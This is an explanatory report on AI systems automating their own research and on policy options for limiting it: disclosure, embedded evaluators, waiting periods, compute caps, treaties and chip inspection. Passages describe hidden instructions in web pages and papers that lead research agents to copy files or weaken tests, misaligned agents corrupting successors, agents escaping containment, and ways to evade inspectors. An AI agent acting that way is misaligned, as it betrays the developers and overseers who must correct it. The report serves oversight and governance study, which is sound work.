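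Today, a company that wanted to misuse its research would need the cooperation of many people, any of whom could object, resign or tell a journalist. AI agents that do as they are told would remove much of this check. A handful of executives could then direct the work, and outsiders might learn of it only when its results appeared. A government that took over such a company, or ran its own, could do the same.

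Companies have reasons to keep their best research models to themselves. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues thought $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a developer short of chips should use them for its own research unless customers would pay more than $1 million for the same computing power. Releasing the model would also help rivals. A developer could instead sell a weaker version and keep the full one. Anthropic has already limited how much its Fable 5 model will help with frontier AI research.

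For now, AI companies are also under strong pressure to release their models, because they need revenue and investors want evidence that a company is ahead. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI training company Mechanize, told Transformer in 2025 that companies weren't holding back much better models, because they didn't have any. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still put most of their strongest models on sale, and rivals soon overtook them. Staff also change jobs and take ideas with them.

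Davidson expects that once a company's own agents drive most of its progress, the company will benefit more from keeping a new model secret and using it for research than from selling it. This hasn't clearly happened yet, and competition would make it harder for one company to gain lasting control. But if research kept accelerating, secrecy would matter more, because rivals would have less chance to notice the lead and respond before it became too large.

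### Agents with an insider's access

AI research agents need access to the training code they edit and the models they test. Sarma and colleagues warn that these agents have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took control of one could steal these or subtly influence how future AI systems develop.

An attacker might subvert a company's AI agents without breaking into the company, by hiding instructions in the web pages, software libraries and research papers the agents read. An agent that mistook these instructions for its supervisor's orders could copy a file to the wrong place or weaken a test. A trick that fooled one agent might also fool thousands of copies of it, whereas a spy would have to recruit employees one by one.

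The danger could also come from the agent itself. Several people at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe worried that a misaligned agent might use its place in the research process to pursue its own goals. This risk is more speculative than an outside attack. The break-ins of July 2026 showed that agents could get past containment and reach other organisations' systems, but those agents weren't trying to corrupt a successor.

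In some ways, a company can control AI agents more tightly than it can control employees. It can give each agent access only to the files it needs, record every command, block its internet access and delete it when the job is done. Few people would accept working under such conditions. These measures should make supervised agents much safer if the company keeps them in place even when they hinder the work.

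### Interviews with 25 researchers

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about these dangers for 40 to 60 minutes each, after inviting 182 people. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences, and ten through personal contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier developers and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits.

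Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The number depends on how one reads the answers. Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 in Field and colleagues' chart who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Either way, we can't infer from this sample what share of all AI researchers agree. People who write about self-improvement, or who accept an invitation to discuss it, probably take it more seriously than others. Field and colleagues sought out people with contrary views but acknowledge that their sample wasn't random.

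The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 18 interviewees feared faster AI research would amplify every other risk, and 17 worried that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six raised the concentration of power, and six feared people losing their jobs or relevance. One professor expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

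Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Field and colleagues classified the answers of the 20 people with clear views on what companies would do. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would vary or gave a mixed answer. Those who expected secrecy most often mentioned competitive advantage and scarce computing power, while those who expected release pointed to the need for revenue. Some thought the government would intervene, and one said the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself.

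The researchers disagreed most about how far the process would go. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human researchers. People at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas for it, and they often expected AI to find good ideas harder. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth.

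Neither employees of frontier developers nor academics are neutral judges of whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The employees see unreleased models and have watched past predictions of failure turn out wrong, but they may have joined because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers benefit from hype. Academics have less to gain from hype, but some said that colleagues might mock them for taking the idea seriously. A professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away and that Chinese companies were mainly interested in applications that make money.

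The researchers also disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw problems in applying them. One problem is that a precise threshold, such as a test score, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger. A vague threshold fits the danger better, but nobody can be sure when a company has crossed it.

The interviews predate the agents of 2026, and concern among employees has since become more public. By August 2026, according to Field, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling its pace. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories were also self-selected, so the statement doesn't measure majority opinion either, but the worry is now hard to dismiss as the view of a few outsiders.

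### If progress doesn't compound

Sceptics can accept that AI will do much more research and still doubt that progress will run away. Toner and colleagues describe two ways it could fail to do so. In a "fizzle", AI automates more and more of the work, but each round of research produces too little improvement to sustain the next, and capabilities level off. In an "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that further progress needs something AI can't yet do. AI research might then move quickly with people still central to it.

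The current evidence leaves both possibilities open. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of $r$ is close to the borderline between growth that accelerates and growth that dies away. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at choosing a direction. Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the matter in advance. Sceptics can say that the tasks AI has mastered were the easy ones, while believers can say that the remaining obstacle will soon be overcome, as earlier ones were.

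If the sceptics are right, the objections about lost time and concentrated power become much weaker, though a company that got a steady fivefold speed-up could still move faster than its regulators. The other three objections don't depend on compounding. Even if AI progress is slowing, reviewers can have eight times as much code to read, a flawed model can grade its successor's answers, and an attacker can take over a research agent.

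### If people find and fix the failures

Other sceptics think AI's mistakes are real but manageable, because developers find them and improve their methods. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes as human review declined. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but not against slower damage such as code becoming harder to maintain.

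Serious failures can also lead to quick correction when they are obvious. In March 2026 Transformer relayed a report that Amazon had called its engineers to a meeting about a series of incidents involving AI coding tools. One faulty change had contributed to a six-hour outage of its website and app. Customers notice an outage, but they wouldn't notice if a biased test made a new model look slightly safer than it was, and the developer might not either.

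A list of repaired failures therefore can't establish that most failures get repaired. A company can estimate how many its reviewers miss by planting faults in its agents' work. Suppose it plants 50, and the reviewers find 40 of them along with 20 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers are catching 80%, so there were about 25 real faults and about five remain. The estimate would be too low if the real faults were subtler, which is likely when a capable agent is hiding something.

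Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, by Chan and colleagues, to test whether a company's normal oversight catches an AI system that has been told to subvert the research process. If companies published good results from such tests, the sceptics' case would be far stronger. Without them, outsiders can fairly say that developers fix many of the faults they find, but can't judge how many they miss.

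### What changes when people leave the process

Even when people supervise automated work, reviewers can be overloaded and agents can have the same access as insiders. A developer can reduce both problems without banning agents by merging important code no faster than people can understand it and by restricting what each agent can access. Models can also pass flaws to their successors under supervision, since they already write training data and grade answers. People can still try to catch these flaws with tests and data that don't come from the same line of models, but they lose that independent check if AI systems also choose the tests and judge the results.

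The danger of losing time grows with automation but becomes extreme only near full automation, because automating the last tenth of the work speeds it up far more than automating any earlier tenth. The danger of concentrated power grows in a similar way, because a company that still needs thousands of researchers has thousands of people who could refuse to help or speak out.

These differences depend on what supervisors actually do. If they approve work they couldn't explain, the company is almost as exposed to inherited flaws and rapid, hidden progress as it would be without supervisors, even though a person signs off on every decision.

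## Testing whether a limit on automated AI research could hold

The wording of a limit matters as much as its strictness. If a limit only requires companies to keep people in charge, a company could claim to comply even if its staff approve work they couldn't explain. To judge any proposal, we need to know exactly what it limits, who could see a breach, and how much a cheater would gain before anyone caught it.

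The gain depends on how fast automated research runs. If a developer breaks a limit that its rivals obey, works $S$ times as fast as they do and escapes notice for $T$ months, it gets ahead by

$$(S-1)\,T$$

months of ordinary progress. At twice its rivals' pace, a cheater gains a year of progress in a year. At five times their pace, it needs only three months. Yearly inspections that are good enough now could therefore become useless without anyone changing the rules.

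Many of the people who build frontier AI think the means to enforce a limit don't exist yet. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,224 people had signed by August 2026, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted in Fortune (2026). The 1,134 people who signed it at its launch in July included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so a company could endorse the letter and carry on as before.

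### Reporting how much research AI does

Under the weakest option, developers would regularly disclose how much of their research they had automated, with no limit on the automation itself. Toner and colleagues suggest reporting measures such as how a company divides its computing power between experiments designed by people and by AI, how often people step in, and how far its best internal model is ahead of its best public one. Companies could give the government the sensitive details and publish a more general account.

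Some of these measures are easy to manipulate. If an agent proposes an experiment and a researcher changes one setting, the company could credit the design to the researcher when it wants to look cautious and to the agent when it wants to impress investors. Employees would know if the figures were misleading, but Toner and colleagues note that most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct.

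Some participants in their workshop also worried that a strict legal duty to disclose could backfire. Companies already share information informally with government agencies, and a duty might lead them to let lawyers decide what to disclose. However, informal sharing with agencies doesn't help a rival that would slow down if it could see others doing the same.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two state laws that cover companies' internal use of models, require some reporting. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who warn of a catastrophic danger, even if the company has done nothing illegal. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

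Neither law limits automation. A company could hand nearly all its research to agents and comply with SB 53 if it assessed and described the risks. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such safety documents change much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one version for the law and another "for real".

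### Putting evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that each frontier developer first give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. Outsiders working inside a company can check its figures against its records. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

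Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The voluntary White House accord encourages similar steps.

METR's review of Anthropic, which began before this commitment and is separate from it, shows how much outsiders can learn from such access. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 as they had been earlier. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, they improved 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that share.

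Public information would have shown less acceleration. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training one of these models in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October.

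Evaluators in a review like this can report what they see, but the company still decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, read the report and thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold of a sustained doubling, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to the report that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

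McCandlish also defended Anthropic's redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Good evidence that a company is automating its research may indeed teach others how to do it. Bank supervisors deal with a similar problem by keeping what they learn confidential and having the power to act on it, which METR does not have.

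METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But a company can still influence evaluators because it can end their access. Mowshowitz thinks the labs, to protect their intellectual property, are already giving evaluators less than the full employee-like access they promised. The arrangement would be much stronger if the law specified who chose the evaluators, what they could see and who received their unredacted findings.

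### Requiring a person's approval

In 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed the Beijing red line against AI copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. The idea can therefore attract support on both sides, but the red line permits any amount of automation as long as somebody approves it.

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed saw further problems. One expected verifying compliance to be "a nightmare". Another thought a red line could hold back useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. A third called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since a crude rule is hard to argue with.

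Approval means more if a rule requires it only for a few important decisions. Nobody can understand 10,000 code changes a week, but a developer might start only 20 large training runs a year. A rule could require a named person to approve each of those runs, each new model's first use in research, and each change to the systems that monitor agents. That person would have to explain the decision to an evaluator without help from AI, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

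AISI could help define these decisions. In October 2026 it published a post on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them. The resulting standards won't be binding by themselves, but an evaluator could check a company against them, and a legislature could later make them compulsory.

### Making new models wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model (NTV, *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı*, 2026). During that period, the company could use the model for some safety and alignment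 work, but not to make later models more capable.

Such a rule sets a minimum time between a model and any successor it helps build, however fast AI gets. A 90-day wait would allow at most four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait would allow six. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which allows 26. The company recently finished three models a month or two apart, so a 90-day wait would probably have kept each out of the work on the next, while a 14-day wait would have changed little.

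The rule doesn't limit how much progress each round brings, and agents running on the previous model can keep working. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable, so a company could improve its models' capabilities a good deal under the safety exemption. It could also describe a much better model as an update to an old one. Still, an evaluator with access to a company's job records could see which model its agents were using, which is much easier than judging whether a person understood their work.

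Anthropic's 14 days are well short of what Amodei himself recommended. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* presents this as a sign of the pressure on the company to keep pace. Anthropic did postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said no security incident prompted the delay. This delay is better evidence of voluntary caution than a pause after a break-in, although Anthropic alone will decide when to resume.

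### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Any developer can slow down by itself, but an agreement between rivals to do so could be illegal. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to release fewer models, or to release them later, restrains trade even if everyone has good reasons for making it. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

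Competition authorities have pursued carmakers over agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements harmed the public, whereas AI developers would say that theirs protected it. But the US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978, when an engineers' society claimed that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

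Companies could more safely agree on how to test a model or report an incident, since these standards leave each company free to set its own pace. They could also slow down without an agreement if each saw that the others had done so, and evaluators' public reports would help them see this. A law imposing the same waiting period on everyone would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with one another.

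A regulator would also address a reasonable suspicion about Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every company slows equally, the leader stays ahead. The regulator would still have to make sure the rules didn't protect the leader from competitors who were just as safe.

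Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. According to Outlook India, he suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would not limit self-improvement, since a model can help build its successor without being released.

Congress could impose a waiting period, but President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favor, the waiting period would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks that would be hard at today's level of concern, although four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down. He thinks narrower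 measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies secure their model weights, are more likely to pass.

### Capping the computing power for agents' experiments

A government could instead limit how much computing power AI agents use for experiments. AI research depends heavily on chips, so a low enough cap would slow even a company with thousands of excellent agents. Researchers could still use AI to write code or read papers.

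The difficulty is deciding which experiments count as the agents' own. An agent could design 500 experiments and ask a researcher to submit them all with one click. A cap on all experiments, whoever designs them, would close this loophole and be easier to check, because a cloud provider can measure a customer's total use without knowing who designed what. But it would also restrict human researchers and safety work.

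A fixed cap on computing power also gets weaker over time. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling threefold a year, after three years a company can do with its allowance what would have taken 27 times as much computing power at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research that makes AI more efficient, and each reduction would give companies another chance to oppose the change.

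### Banning it

Some American politicians want to go further than Amodei. In September, Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI, with civil and criminal liability, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which Casar describes in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* as AI "too powerful for humans to control".

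Khanna would ban AI self-improvement, while Casar and Sanders would ban superintelligence. A ban on self-improvement could apply before anything dangerous exists, but it would have to distinguish the forbidden practice from the use of coding agents, which every developer uses. A ban on superintelligence would not affect those agents, but a company might not know it had built something uncontrollable until it was too late. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

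The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that sets numerical limits instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run of more than $10^{24}$ calculations, or more than $10^{23}$ for further training of an existing model. The first figure is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Governments would have to monitor every computing cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022.

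Under these limits, agents could still write code and run small experiments, but nobody could legally use the results to train a frontier successor. The draft also restricts research that would weaken the cap by letting people build dangerous AI with less computation. Inspectors would find this restriction much harder to enforce, because a researcher can think of such methods without using any chips.

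### Finding the chips and reading the work

To enforce a limit on computing power, inspectors first have to find the data centres. A frontier data centre uses as much electricity as a city and needs huge cooling systems, so inspectors can find the largest ones using satellite images and power companies' records. They can then count the chips. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and these companies could register each chip by serial number and report who bought it. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there.

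Next, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step, with heavy traffic between them, while the load from customers rises and falls during the day. Inspectors might tell training from customer use by measuring power and network traffic. But an agent that writes code for the next frontier model uses chips in much the same way as a customer's agent that writes code for a bank. To tell those two apart, inspectors have to see the instructions, the code or the results.

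A company could show an inspector a false record of its work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to detect this for training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training, and the company would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then rerun small parts of the training to check whether the recorded training produced those weights.

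Inspectors can also examine a random sample of jobs. If 5% of a company's jobs break the rules, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 6%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a company that ignores a limit altogether, but likely to miss one that breaks it only for its most important experiments.

Even complete computer records don't show whether the person who approved a job understood it, so an inspector has to question staff to find out. Each step of verification therefore needs more access than the last, and more access gives the inspector a better chance to steal the company's methods.

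### What a hidden cluster could do

A cheater might avoid all this by running its research on chips that inspectors don't know about. The table shows what hidden clusters of three sizes could do, assuming each H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The experiment in the last column trains a model with a billion weights on 20 billion pieces of text, which takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ calculations.

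| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach $10^{24}$ calculations | Experiments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 288 |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 28,800 |

MIRI's draft treaty starts monitoring clusters at a small size because even a modest cluster could soon reach the treaty's limit for a single training run. A cluster of 16 chips would need five years to do so, but one of 1,000 would take only a month. The larger cluster would use about as much power as a hospital and could fit in an ordinary industrial building, so satellites would be unlikely to pick it out. At about $30,000 a chip, it would cost roughly $30 million, a small sum for a government or a frontier developer.

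The agents also need chips to run on. If eight chips can serve 32 agents at once, a cheater could run 2,000 agents day and night on half of the 1,000 chips. That is 6,000 eight-hour workdays a day, about as much agent labour as 1,000 OpenAI researchers direct. But the other 500 chips could run only 144 of the experiments a day, so each agent would get one every two weeks. The cheater would do better with 400 agents on 100 chips. The other 900 chips would let each agent run an experiment every day and a half.

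This is a serious research programme, but a developer with a million such chips could run a thousand of the same size. A hidden cluster is therefore a poor way to overtake the leading developers while they keep advancing. It would be more dangerous during a long halt, when the cheater could build on several years of small improvements while everyone else stood still. It would also be more useful to someone who had stolen a frontier model and only wanted to improve it.

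The estimate is very rough, because the number of agents per chip varies with the model and small experiments don't always predict what works in large ones. But even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, inspectors who only look for huge data centres will miss a meaningful amount of research. To find it, they would have to trace chips from the factory, which is harder for the millions that companies have already sold.

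### Missiles and centrifuges

According to Scientific American, Anthropic has pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for slowing AI. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, with inspectors from each country watching the other.

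That treaty's inspectors faced a problem similar to telling forbidden AI work from permitted work. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and continued to make the SS-25, which it allowed. Because the two missiles had similar first stages, American inspectors lived beside the factory, checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and could X-ray what was inside. The Soviet Union had the same right at an American plant in Utah. Inspection worked until it ended in 2001, but it could not preserve the treaty, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile.

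Iraq shows how inspection can fail. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at a site called Tuwaitha. Iraq was also secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site, but the inspectors had little power to look beyond what it had declared. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations gave them much wider powers.

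An evaluator who sees only the projects a company chooses to show is in the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha. To do better, evaluators need a full list of the company's chips and the right to examine any job on them without warning. This access is feasible for a few American developers with well-known locations, if Congress requires it. A waiting period for new models would be a good first limit to enforce this way, because job records can reveal a breach within days. A company caught after a week would gain only about a month of progress, even if it were moving five times as fast as its rivals.

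Such access would be much harder to arrange between the United States and China. Their new dialogue on AI has produced no public plan for inspections, and Chinese commentators distrust the American calls for restraint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days before it suggested a pause in June. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

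Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. The controls would limit how much research China could automate if talks failed, but they also give Beijing a reason to hide its chips. The two governments could start by letting each other count the chips at their largest data centres. The counts would reveal little about how either country trains its models, but they would show roughly the most research each could run there, whether people or agents directed it.
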